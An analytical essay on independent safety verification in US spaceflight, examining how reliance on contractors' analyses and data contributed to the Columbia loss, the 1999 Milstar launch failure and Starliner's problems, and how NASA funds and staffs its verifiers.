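At the Energy Department's nuclear buildings, the contractor writes the safety analysis and the government approves it. NASA had a similar arrangement for much of the Space Shuttle. In January 2003, foam insulation struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch. A team of NASA and contractor engineers relied on a Boeing calculation to conclude that the damage was not dangerous, and NASA's managers accepted the conclusion without examining the analysis. On February 1, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and *Columbia* broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

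### The Space Flight Operations Contract

In the mid-1990s NASA managed 86 Shuttle contracts with 56 companies on a shrinking budget. In March 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, urged NASA to hand Shuttle operations to a single company. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Kraft report called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that needed considerably less NASA oversight.

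The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that advises NASA and Congress, thought this suggested complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, objected more specifically in a letter to President Clinton. A contractor team and a government team had always checked each other's work at Kennedy, and Garcia thought the plan to remove this check was the biggest threat to crews since the *Challenger* accident.

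Lockheed Martin and Rockwell formed a joint company, United Space Alliance, which signed NASA's Space Flight Operations Contract on October 1, 1996. Boeing bought Rockwell's share that December. United Space Alliance prepared the orbiters, planned missions and trained crews, and it took over many safety inspections that NASA employees had done. NASA still owned the Shuttles, managed the overall safety process and decided when to launch, but it now monitored the contractor's work largely through audits and surveillance.

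The contract required United Space Alliance to meet a series of safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee, but it also let the company keep 35% of whatever it saved. NASA had fewer people to notice if a saving went too far. From 1993 to 2002, the number of NASA employees working on the Shuttle fell by 55%, from 3,781 to 1,718, while the contractors' workforce fell by 40%. The number of contractor workers per NASA employee rose from about seven to about nine.

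United Space Alliance delegated hazard analysis to Boeing, which moved much of the safety analysis even further from NASA. By 2001 the Shuttle program no longer required Boeing to analyze hazards to the vehicle as a whole, only to individual subsystems. Analyzing subsystems individually can easily miss hazards like foam falling off the fuel tank and hitting the orbiter.

In 2000 a team reviewing Shuttle safety warned NASA against letting its safety office become merely a "safety auditor". An auditor can confirm that a contractor followed its procedure for analyzing debris, but only someone able to do the analysis can judge whether the result is right.

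### The foam strike

*Columbia* lifted off on January 16, 2003. The next day, photo analysts saw that a large piece of debris from the external fuel tank had hit the left wing about 81 seconds into the flight. No camera had a clear view of the impact, and one was out of focus because nobody had maintained its lens properly.

That afternoon, before any analysis started, managers at NASA and United Space Alliance agreed that the strike was a low concern and could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They estimated the debris had struck at about 750 feet per second and an angle of less than 20 degrees. The board later called these estimates remarkably accurate in its chapter on the mission, reprinted by Spaceflight Now.

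The engineers studying the strike became the Debris Assessment Team. Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance led it together, and Boeing supplied the damage calculations.

### What Crater computed

Boeing used a formula called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the orbiter. Engineers had adapted it from a 1966 equation for damage by micrometeoroids:

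p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth of the hole, and *L*, *d* and ρ₁ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is the component of the debris's velocity perpendicular to the tile, and *V\** is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S* and ρ₂ are the strength and density of the tile. The number 0.0195 is an empirical constant, so the formula's accuracy depends on the tests used to derive it.

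Those tests had used small projectiles and single tiles, because nobody believed that large debris could hit the orbiter. The table compares the limits of the tests and the formula with the values for *Columbia*.

| Quantity | Tested or valid range | Foam that hit *Columbia* |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
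| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam was about 400 times larger than the largest test piece, and the team thought at the time that it might be 640 times larger. Its speed and density were within the limits, which may have made the formula look more suitable than it was.

The effect of size can be calculated from the formula. One test projectile was a cylinder 3 inches long and 3/8 inch across. If speed, angle and materials are the same, the predicted depth is proportional to (L/d)^0.45 × d:

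- Test cylinder: (3 ÷ 0.375)^0.45 × 0.375 = 0.96
- Foam: (20 ÷ 6)^0.45 × 6 = 10.3

Crater therefore predicts a hole about 11 times as deep for the foam. No test had shown whether damage really increases in this way.

For *Columbia*, the Crater formula predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which meant re-entry could burn through the aluminum structure underneath if the prediction was right. The team discounted the result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests, so engineers considered it "conservative". Crater also did not account for the dense bottom layer of each tile, which the engineers assumed would stop the foam.

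The dense layer was a real reason to expect less damage, but nobody had tested it against debris this large. Crater's reputation for overestimating damage was an even weaker reason, because it was based on debris of a few cubic inches at most. Nobody knew whether the formula would overestimate or underestimate the damage from larger pieces.

The foam had actually hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels instead of tiles. The team assessed these panels with a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 by firing small pieces of ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees. The foam hit the panels in only one of the team's scenarios, at an angle of 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that a panel could withstand foam at up to 21 degrees. This new limit was the same as the angle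 in that scenario, so it looks as if the team chose it to justify the result instead of calculating it. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the limit, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

After the accident, the board had a piece of foam fired at a leading-edge panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. The board found Crater "inadequate" for evaluating debris damage.

The senior engineers who knew Crater best worked at Boeing's plant in Huntington Beach, California, and had performed or overseen the analysis on every earlier mission. Boeing finished moving the work to Houston that same month. The Houston engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice, and had reservations about applying it to this foam. The engineer did not consult Huntington Beach, which the board attributed partly to the contractual arrangements for the move. The senior engineers had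 no test data on large debris either, so they could not have supplied the right answer, but they might have said sooner that Crater couldn't.

### Three requests for pictures

Military telescopes or satellites could perhaps have photographed the wing in orbit. Engineers asked for pictures by three separate routes:

- On January 17, the head of the photo analysts asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at Kennedy. Hale contacted a military representative on January 22.
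- On January 21, a United Space Alliance manager whose employees were on the team asked NASA's Lambert Austin what it would take to get pictures. Austin telephoned the Defense Department but described the call as information gathering.
- The same day, the Debris Assessment Team had Rocha make a request. Rocha sent it to the engineering directorate, outside the mission's chain of command, and Shuttle managers came to regard it as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed.

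On January 22, the military began preparing to take pictures of Columbia. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures. They did not, and NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. The board found that Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team.

The team learned that it would have to show a "mandatory need" for pictures of the damage. This was close to impossible, because the engineers needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

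Ham worried that turning the orbiter would interrupt the science experiments, and reportedly said that nothing could be done about any damage anyway. Managers also doubted that the pictures would be good enough. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's best cameras could do, and the board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out. Managers had not tested the belief that the crew was beyond help, either. NASA later concluded in a study for the board that a rescue by the Shuttle *Atlantis* would have been risky but feasible if managers had recognized the damage early enough.

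### How the uncertainty disappeared

On January 24 the engineers presented their results to Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room. So many colleagues came that some stood in the hallway. An hour later, McCormack summarized the results for the Mission Management Team without showing the engineers' charts. The table shows the result at each stage, from the computer output to the official record.

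| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Crater's output | Damage deeper than the tile |
| Engineers' briefing, 7:00 a.m. | No safety problem shown, but the point of impact is uncertain and the foam is hundreds of times larger than anything in Crater's database |
| Managers' meeting, 8:00 a.m. | No burn-through expected; "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris and where it hit; Crater described as the official tool |
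| Engineering support log, 8:59 a.m. | No safety problem, but tiles will probably need repair |
| Official minutes of the managers' meeting | No mention of the strike |

McCormack passed on some of the uncertainty, but the managers did not hear that the formula was being used far outside its tested range, the most important reason to distrust the answer. They asked no technical questions about the analysis and did not request a written report. Ham restated the result as a need to repair tiles after landing, and McCormack agreed.

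### The case against NASA's managers

Contractor engineers raised concerns, so it would be unfair to blame the accident on a contractor hiding bad news from NASA. Calvin Schomburg, a NASA tile expert whom managers trusted, called Boeing's analysts to ask why they wanted pictures. They replied that something the size of a large cooler had hit the orbiter at 500 miles an hour. When they asked why they were working so hard if managers already thought the damage was minor, Schomburg told them they were new and would learn from the exercise. Schomburg was not an expert on the carbon panels, but managers never asked whether his tile expertise was enough.

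The contractors were divided too. A senior United Space Alliance manager agreed that pictures were not needed, and two days after the briefing Boeing's engineers told Rocha they were confident in their analysis. Even if managers had listened more carefully, they would still have heard the wrong conclusion, though with strong warnings.

The managers didn't need to understand Crater to order the pictures, so the lack of independent analysis doesn't excuse their failure to do so. But a NASA specialist who knew the formula might have asked how large the test pieces were. The Shuttle's flight software had outside verifiers to ask such questions, whereas the board's account mentions no independent check of Boeing's debris calculations.

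### Safety staff who depended on the program

NASA's own safety staff were supposed to challenge weak analysis, but the board described them as "present but passive" at meetings. One safety contractor asked whether safety staff had been involved in the debris analysis, learned that a colleague had taken part and agreed with it, and did not pursue the matter.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed this weakness to how safety work was funded and how little information safety staff had. Programs "bought" safety services from NASA's centers, so the Shuttle program paid the people who checked its work. Safety staff had little ability to do detailed analysis of their own. They could approve the program's work or dispute it in meetings, where the program nearly always had more data. At Johnson Space Center, one official held safety roles for the center, the program and headquarters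 at the same time, and ran a prelaunch review that covered that official's own activities.

Bryan O'Connor's case suggests that an independent-minded safety chief was not enough. O'Connor had resigned as head of the Shuttle program in the 1990s because NASA was moving control of it to Johnson, which he considered a safety issue. By 2003 he was back as NASA's top safety official, but when a colleague called about getting pictures of *Columbia*, he deferred to the Shuttle's managers.

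### The independent technical authority

Warwick reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, described the organizational cause of the accident as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances". The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before flying again.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main organizational recommendation was an independent technical authority that would control the Shuttle's technical requirements and alone could grant waivers from them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted headquarters to control and pay for the Shuttle's safety staff.

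The board's models for the authority were two Navy submarine programs and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks Air Force launches. The board credited Aerospace with significantly reducing engineering errors and cited a failure rate of 2.9% for launches Aerospace checked, against 14.6% for commercial ones. The two groups used different rockets, so the figures don't show how much of the gap was due to the checking. The submarine programs are probably the better precedent for the authority, because Aerospace can only advise.

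NASA responded to the loss of *Columbia* in part by creating the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. The center, based at Langley Research Center in Virginia, runs its own tests and analyses on difficult problems in any program. It can repeat a contractor's calculation or test its assumptions, which addresses the *Columbia* problem quite directly. However, it still has to learn of a problem in time, and *Columbia* was in orbit for only 16 days.

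NASA also set up technical authorities, who are engineering, safety and medical officials funded from outside the program. A program needs their agreement on important safety decisions, and disputes can go up to the NASA administrator. This is weaker than what the board wanted, because the administrator is also responsible for cost and schedule.

There seems to be no public tally of how often these officials or the center have reversed a program's judgment, and a tally would miss cases in which a manager changed plans because a refusal was likely. The best-known dispute was about foam on the Shuttle's external tank, which again shed a large piece on the first flight after the accident, in 2005, as BTW Media recounts. In June 2006, O'Connor and NASA's chief engineer recommended against launching *Discovery* until engineers had redesigned more of the foam. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled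 them, partly because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the orbiter. *Discovery* returned safely.

This time the objection at least reached NASA's leadership. The Shuttle then flew until 2011 without another loss, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two orbiters in 113 flights, and at that rate there was about a two-in-three chance that all 22 flights after *Columbia* would succeed.

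### Starliner and the recent warnings

The closest recent parallel is Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had thruster trouble while carrying two astronauts to the space station in 2024. Boeing was confident that the capsule could bring them home, but NASA's engineers were less sure of the thruster predictions. The agency returned the capsule empty and brought the astronauts back on a SpaceX capsule. Unlike in the case of *Columbia*, NASA acted without waiting for proof that the vehicle was dangerous.

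NASA took 21 months to classify the Starliner flight as a serious mishap, a delay that the NASA Office of Inspector General partly blamed on ambiguous reporting rules. The auditors also questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing and found that NASA had authorized further flights too early. NASA eventually classified the mishap as "Type A", its most serious category, and four months after releasing the report still had no firm date for the next flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028 because it needs further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

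When the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel released its 2025 annual report, NASA said the panel still listed technical authority, the workforce and the way NASA buys spacecraft among the agency's biggest challenges. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the panel was preparing to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for Artemis IV, a mission to land astronauts on the Moon. The panel can only advise, as it did in 1995 when it objected to the Kraft report.

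## What the contractor hands over to the verifier

During *Columbia*'s last flight, NASA's managers could have asked to see Boeing's damage calculation and the tests behind it. An outside verifier may first have to find out whether the contractor must provide such material, because most of what a verifier needs belongs to someone else.

| What the verifier needs | Who usually holds it | What the verifier uses it for |
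|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The buyer has the general ones, and the contractor has the detailed ones it derived from them | Deciding what counts as an error |
| Models and simulators | The contractor and its subcontractors | Repeating an analysis with different assumptions |
| Source code, and the data loaded with it | The developer of each component | Examining the version that will actually run |
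| Test and flight data | The contractor, or whoever operates the vehicle | Comparing predictions with results |
| Test equipment | The contractor | Running tests that the contractor did not choose |
| Defect logs | The contractor | Seeing which faults recur and whether anyone fixed them |
| People to question | The contractor and its subcontractors | Learning what nobody wrote down |

A verifier can spend more to depend less on what the contractor hands over. The Aerospace Corporation, for example, builds its own rocket models and collects its own telemetry.

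### Deliverables and data rights

A government contract normally lists the data that the contractor must deliver. In American defense contracts this is the Contract Data Requirements List, which gives the content, format, recipient and due date of each item. If a verifier wants something that isn't on the list, the buyer has to rely on the contractor's goodwill or pay to change the contract. The due date can matter as much as the content, because a test report due 30 days after a test is little use if the launch is two weeks after the test.

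Data rights are a separate matter. They determine what the government may do with data once it has them, and under Defense Department rules they depend mostly on who paid for the development:

- If the government paid for everything, it usually gets "unlimited rights" and can share the data with anyone.
- If both paid, it usually gets "government purpose rights" and can share the data with other companies for government work.
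- If the contractor paid, the government can use the data internally but generally needs permission to pass them to another company. The rules make an exception for support contractors that advise the government, under confidentiality terms.

Proprietary restrictions are awkward for verification because many verifiers are private companies, and some might later compete with the developer. Developers have a real interest in protecting designs they paid for, so a restriction is not necessarily an excuse to withhold information.

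The government can have rights to data without having a copy of the data. For example, it may hold unlimited rights to a simulator but be unable to run it because nobody ordered a copy.

NASA's software rules require the agency's project manager to give the verifiers access to the artifacts, source code and data they need. The agency's software assurance standard, reproduced in NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, calls this a key responsibility of the project and has the verifiers report at project reviews which artifacts they still need. But the manager can pass on only what NASA obtains from the developer under the contract.

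NASA's position is weaker when the contractor hires the verifier. The agency's monitoring team may then have to ask the contractor or the verifier for the findings. If the team suspects that the verifier's analysis is poor and wants to examine the software itself, NASA expects it to negotiate access with the contractor, even though NASA is paying for the software.

### The Milstar constant

On April 30, 1999, the launch of a Titan IV rocket carrying a Milstar military communications satellite failed, the last of the three Titan IV failures that led to the Broad Area Review. The satellite cost about $800 million and the rocket $433 million. The Air Force's accident report attributed the failure to a single mistyped number and the process that failed to catch it. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* traces the number through each organization that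 handled it. The paper uses the accident to promote a new theory of accidents, but it takes its facts from the Air Force report.

The Titan's upper stage, the Centaur, had a navigation unit that measured how fast the stage was rolling. A digital filter adjusted the measurement so that the stage would not react to fuel sloshing inside the satellite. One of the filter's constants should have been −1.992476, but an engineer at Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, entered its exponent as zero instead of one, which made it −0.1992476.

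With this constant, the filter reduced the measured roll rate to almost zero, so the flight control software issued commands as if the Centaur stage weren't rolling. The stage rolled back and forth, its fuel sloshed, and it began to tumble. It spent almost 85% of its control propellant steadying itself after the first engine burn and ran out after the second. The satellite ended up in an orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles high instead of at 22,300 miles.

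The filter was unnecessary. The satellite's manufacturer had asked for it while designing the first Milstar and later withdrew the request, but Lockheed Martin kept it for consistency.

A Lockheed Martin memo of December 1997 listed the correct value and gave the location of an electronic copy. In February 1999, a software engineer combining more than 700 flight constants from various sources found that the electronic file was gone. The engineer started from a different file and typed in the filter's five constants by hand, and the engineer's supervisor did not check them.

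The number then passed the following checks. Analex was the independent verifier, and it divided the work between two offices.

| Who checked | What they examined | Why the error passed |
|---|---|---|
| The Lockheed Martin engineer responsible for the constants' design | A printout of the flight values, compared by eye with the 1997 memo | The two documents wrote numbers in different formats |
| Lockheed Martin's quality assurance staff | The sign-off report | They checked only that it had the right signatures |
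| Honeywell, which wrote the navigation software | Its own software | It did not have the flight values |
| Lockheed Martin's simulation laboratory | The flight software with simulated filter values | The laboratory's file came from the correct design values |
| Analex's Denver office, by simulation | The flight software with default constants | The flight value was not in the simulation |
| Analex's Denver office, by comparing lists | The flight values and the tables they came from | Both contained the same wrong number |
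| Analex's Cleveland office | The design value, −1.992476 | The design was correct |
| An engineer at the launch site on launch day | The gyroscopes, using a program with default constants | The gyroscopes were working |

Most of these people did the check they were supposed to do, but nobody ran the software with the values that would be used in flight.

Analex could have caught the error, but its Denver engineers tested with default filter constants instead of the real ones. They believed their simulation, which treated the rocket as a rigid body, would not exercise the filter enough to validate the real constants. After the accident, they found that the real constants would have exposed the error. Lockheed Martin's laboratory could have caught it too. It was built to be able to run the flight values, but the current staff didn't know this because the knowledge had been lost during a series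 of corporate mergers.

Analex's Cleveland office had the correct number in a design report, and its Denver office had the wrong one in its tables. Comparing the two would have taken a minute, but neither office was assigned to do it. Under an agreement with Analex, Lockheed Martin supplied the reference list, known as the "truth baseline", and Denver checked only that the values were within range and matched the list. Denver's engineers did not know that someone had typed in the filter values by hand.

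In this case, the verifier, Analex, had its own staff and simulation but still relied on the developer to define the correct result. Analex had designed this process, and Lockheed Martin and the government had both approved it.

Lockheed Martin had one more chance to catch the error about a week before launch, when its staff at Cape Canaveral noticed that the roll rates were much lower than expected. A guidance engineer left a voice mail for the designers in Denver and emailed a supervisor who was on vacation. When the supervisor returned, the lead designer told him or her that the filter values had recently changed, so the readings should change too, and both accepted this explanation. The Denver engineers never asked to see the data from the Cape or spoke to the engineer who had raised the concern.

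The Air Force was poorly placed to notice any of this. Leveson reports that the program office considered the Centaur's software mature and had nobody working on it full-time. The office relied on the Aerospace Corporation to monitor the software's development and testing, but had cut that support by more than half since 1994.

### Starliner and the fixed-price contract

Boeing's Starliner capsule had a similar gap in its testing. On its first flight to orbit, in December 2019, the uncrewed capsule read the time from its Atlas V rocket too early, which set its clock about 11 hours off. As a result, the capsule missed an engine burn and could not reach the International Space Station. During the flight, engineers found and corrected a second software error that could have made the discarded service module bump into the capsule during the return.

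Boeing had tested the mission in segments instead of running the software from launch to docking. The joint test with the rocket ended when the capsule separated, just before the clock error would have shown up. NASA officials admitted in 2020 that they had watched Boeing's software less closely than that of SpaceX, the other company building a crew capsule, because SpaceX's methods were newer to them. More access alone would not have fixed this, because somebody also had to ask whether the full test existed.

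The type of contract made such questions harder to pursue. In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. The companies own their capsules, and NASA buys rides. Under a fixed price, the company pays for any extra analysis or data NASA requests unless NASA pays for a contract change, so both NASA and the company have a reason to limit requests.

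After thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station with two astronauts in June 2024, NASA commissioned an independent investigation and published the report in February 2026. According to passages quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, the agency's early "hands-off approach" left it without enough data to accept a vehicle that was still under development. Under an early agreement with Boeing, NASA's engineers could not give feedback during key design phases or insist that Boeing resolve the feedback they did submit. According to another passage, quoted in a reader's comment below the article, the propulsion system had lacked the required backup capability for leaving orbit since early development, but nobody identified the flaw until preparations for the crewed launch.

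According to SpaceQ, the report also criticized Boeing for relying on subcontractors without enough oversight. A contractor that never obtained test results from its suppliers cannot hand them over to the verifier.

Some of the most useful data was never recorded. Before Starliner's thrusters failed in 2024, two test flights had sent back telemetry at low rates, and the capsule had no onboard data storage, according to Briefly's *NASA says Boeing, leadership to blame for Starliner*. Engineers lacked the data to diagnose the problems on those two flights and accepted the problems without finding the causes. The root cause of the 2024 failures was also still unknown when the report came out, Aerospace America noted. This kind of evidence needs to be secured while engineers are deciding which sensors and recorders to install.

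NASA also did not use its limited contractual rights to Boeing's flight simulator training data, so it never fully analyzed the simulation failures, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The auditors thought NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. That is probably part of the reason, since people are less likely to ask a company they trust for its data.

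Zimmerman, who opposes closer government supervision, argues instead that the fault lay with Boeing, since SpaceX had the same freedom and built a capsule that works, and that NASA should buy from better companies. SpaceX's record does support this. NASA certified its capsule in 2020, and it had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, so a spacecraft can evidently succeed under a hands-off contract. But NASA chose both companies in 2014 and had more confidence in Boeing than it deserved. A buyer needs access to data partly to find out which of its contractors are good.

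NASA plans to move from "insight" back to "oversight" and to rebuild its own engineering staff, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). NASA and Boeing agreed on redactions of proprietary material before NASA published the investigation report, so outside engineers can check only part of it.

### How dependence does harm

Late artifacts are probably the most common problem. They can be late without any bad faith, because developers under pressure write the code first and the documents afterwards. On the Shuttle's launch-day system, verifiers found a much smaller share of the errors early where the usual documents were missing. The verifier still examines everything in the end, but by then the project has less time and money to make changes.

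Summaries also do damage, because each person who shortens a result leaves out what seems unimportant. On *Columbia*, the foam's size relative to the test pieces was left out between one meeting and the next. The Milstar designers explained away the odd roll rates after hearing them described. People can omit details honestly, often to save a busy manager's time.

Testing a version that differs from the operational one is the most misleading of the failures that involve no dishonesty, because the results are real and can be excellent. Comparing files gives only partial protection. Analex's comparison proved that the Milstar constants had been copied correctly from the table, but the table was wrong. To be safe, someone has to run the operational version with the data that will be loaded into it.

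Selective disclosure, in which a contractor knows of a problem and leaves it out, is the only one of these that normally requires bad faith, though an engineer may omit a failed test because they sincerely think it was a fluke. Energy Department contractors who did not follow record-keeping rules in order to keep their recorded injury rates low are a clearer case of bad faith. A verifier can make concealment harder by asking for complete logs and questioning staff without their managers present, but may still be unable to tell a carefully edited record from one that had no problems to hide.

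Trusting the contractor is therefore not much protection. Everyone involved in the Milstar launch seems to have wanted it to succeed.

### When the verifier gets too close

More documents would not have solved every problem on Milstar. Only the engineers who designed the roll filter understood how it worked, and many of the people who had set up the Centaur's software process had left, taking their knowledge of it with them. One conversation between Analex and the engineer who typed in the constants might have been enough to catch the error.

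The Shuttle's verifiers had many such conversations. They worked within a group of NASA offices and contractors that had to agree on each software change before the developers made it. The National Research Council committee considered this emphasis on openness and consensus a strength, although the contractors did not share proprietary information. NASA's standard also calls for verifiers to attend technical meetings, where they can hear about changes before anyone writes them down.

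But consensus also puts pressure on whoever disagrees. A verifier who doubts a change may have to delay colleagues they will work with for years, over a suspected error that may turn out to be a misunderstanding. NASA's standard forbids "adverse pressures from the development group" on the reporting of findings. That rule can stop a developer from demanding approval of a report, but it can do little about pressure from impatient experts in a meeting.

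This kind of pressure leaves little evidence. When a Shuttle verifier's finding led to no change, the developer may have persuaded the verifier or worn them down, and the counts are the same in both cases.

Keeping outsiders at a distance also causes problems. Scientific American reported that staff raised concerns about data transparency during Starliner's 2024 flight, and that people outside Boeing and NASA's commercial crew program felt particularly excluded. The Shuttle's verifiers partly countered peer pressure by keeping a separate database of issues, so a finding stayed on record even if a developer talked them out of it.

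## Who pays, appoints and can dismiss the verifier

An office that pays for verification can end it to save money, even if it values the work. In 1992 the Space Shuttle program office planned to stop paying its outside software verifiers by October, to save $3.2 million a year. The office told the National Research Council that the verifiers were valuable and that it would keep a robust verification program if money were no issue.

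The office thought it could reasonably drop the verifiers if they did not appreciably reduce risk, or if the reduction was not worth the cost. The committee pointed to the potentially deadly errors the verifiers had already found, and it worried about losing expertise. IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the software. Many of the original developers had left, and managers expected newer programs to draw away more. NASA also planned several major changes to the Shuttle's hardware over the next five years, which would require new code and probably introduce new errors.

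The safety office at Johnson Space Center offered to take over part of the verifiers' work, but its staff would have checked only whether developers followed their procedures and would not have evaluated the software itself. The plan would not have been ready until well after the verifiers had gone. The committee also feared that peer pressure could keep people from raising doubts in a process built on consensus, although it had found no case of this. NASA kept the verifiers, and they were still filing reports in 1999.

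One of the committee's ten members, Roger Fujii, was a manager at Logicon, a company that sold verification services, so the recommendation was good for his industry. But NASA paid for the study, and the NASA office that asked for it wanted to save the money. The committee's case rested largely on recorded errors that NASA could check for itself, and would probably have been much the same without Fujii.

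### From customers' money to an agency budget

Until fiscal year 2004, projects paid NASA's verification facility in West Virginia to examine them. The facility reported in NASA's *Mapping Our Progress* (2003) that it measured its performance largely by customer satisfaction, which it hoped would bring repeat business. It also pledged to "truly exceed the customer's expectations".

A project manager may give verifiers the same survey score for finding a dangerous error in time as for raising few objections and delaying nothing. A verifier that needs the same manager's funding next year therefore has a reason not to pursue awkward questions. Some attention to customers is still sensible, since developers are more likely to act on findings that are timely and clear.

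Charging projects also gave managers a reason not to ask for verification. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) found that NASA had not given the facility a complete list of its software projects, so the facility's staff had to contact NASA's centers and search the agency's websites to identify them. Nobody had assessed whether a $72 million laboratory for the International Space Station needed verification until the auditors raised concerns. The laboratory's managers then concluded that it did. NASA's contract for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory did not include the verification requirement. The auditors blamed weak management controls, so it is uncertain how much the charges contributed to these gaps.

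From fiscal year 2004, NASA paid for verification out of its agency-wide administrative budget, and a board set priorities. The verification program no longer had to win customers, but its customers still had some influence. By 2014, NASA's safety chief chaired the board that recommended projects for funding, and the board included a representative of each mission directorate, whose projects the verifiers checked.

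A central budget can also be too small to cover every project that qualifies. In fiscal year 2014, 17 projects qualified for verification, but the White House's request would have covered only nine. Congress added $7.8 million, which paid for four more. The four left out were three Earth-observing satellites and a communications satellite.

About a third of the program's spending went to facilities and program operations. The NASA Office of Inspector General published plans in which those costs barely changed, while the total budget would fall by $8.1 million between 2014 and 2018, including $7.5 million from checking software. Facilities and operations would then account for 42% of the budget. Some of this spending was hard to defend. NASA had paid $993,000 to replace the roof of a building it did not own. It had also paid $10,930 to a ham company for a student event, plus $2,842 in indirect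 costs added by the building's owner.

In January 2013, before the auditors complained about unrecorded risk, NASA's outside safety panel recommended that the agency formally document why it accepted the risk whenever a qualifying project went without verification. The waivers NASA introduced in response did not explicitly require this documentation. Without a record, a shortage of money can create a technical risk that few people know about, and later projects cannot learn from it.

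TDRS-K's managers did not have to record that the satellite had gone without independent verification, and the project's risk database did not mention the later software fault. The next satellite in the series, TDRS-L, was one of the four projects for which NASA could not fund independent verification in 2014.

### Budget and staff from 2025 to 2027

Beard (2025), in *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*, broke down the White House's proposed cut for fiscal year 2026 by account.

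| NASA account | Fiscal year 2024, $ million | Proposed for 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, Security and Mission Services | 39.2 | 9.9 |
| Exploration | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Space Operations | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Science | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 43.3 | 13.8 |

The last three accounts, which pay for NASA's missions, would have covered 28% of the verification budget, up from 9%. This would have moved the program partway back toward depending on the projects it checks.

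In January 2026 Congress rejected almost all of the cuts proposed for NASA, according to the House Science Committee Democrats (2026). The verification program's share is less clear because NASA had not released its spending plan for the year by April 20. The House Science Committee reported that in April the White House requested $18.8 billion for NASA in fiscal year 2027, 23% less than Congress had provided for 2026.

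West Virginia's members of Congress have probably been the program's best protection. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who helped name the facility, promised to oppose any cut that would affect its workforce or mission. Such support can shield verifiers from NASA's managers, but it depends on local jobs as well as the quality of the checking. It may also have drawbacks. In June 1993 West Virginia University asked two of the state's politicians to help get NASA to pay the building's running costs. NASA agreed the next month, although the auditors could not determine whether either politician had intervened.

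NASA is also giving its own employees more of the verification work, most of which it had left to contractors. In February 2026 the agency issued a directive against over-reliance on outsourced engineering (NASA Watch, *NASA Announces A New Directive*, 2026). The Goddard Space Flight Center, which manages the verification facility, began moving contractors' jobs into the civil service at that facility first, according to an email in NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026). By August the facility, which employed only 44 civil servants in 2014, had hired 51 new ones, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026).

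Civil servants are generally harder to dismiss than contractors, and they do not have to win the next contract. But they work directly for the agency whose missions they check, and their director can still be replaced quickly. NASA Watch reported that Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's safety chief, arrived unexpectedly at the agency's verification facility and immediately relieved its director. It is reasonable for the safety chief to hold that power, since he or she is not responsible for flying the missions.

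### Choosing the reviewers

The people best able to judge a rocket or a space telescope have usually spent their careers building them, often for the company under review or one of its rivals. Thomas Young had been president of Martin Marietta, which later became part of Lockheed Martin. He chaired Lockheed Martin's review of its own failures in 1999, the Defense Science Board's inquiry into satellite programs in 2003 and the Webb telescope review in 2018.

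That history did not soften the 1999 review. Larry Welch's panel on launch failures also criticized a division of responsibility that Welch had helped create. The Webb review raises a subtler issue, because Young had once run Goddard and the board wanted to make Goddard's director responsible for every aspect of the telescope. A former director was well placed to judge what the job required. There is no sign that old loyalties shaped the advice, but a financial disclosure form would not reveal them.

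Conflicts of interest are more worrying when a panel recommends work for its members' employers, as the 2003 inquiry did for the Aerospace Corporation. The advice may have been right, but it would have been more convincing if the company's executives had not been on the panel.

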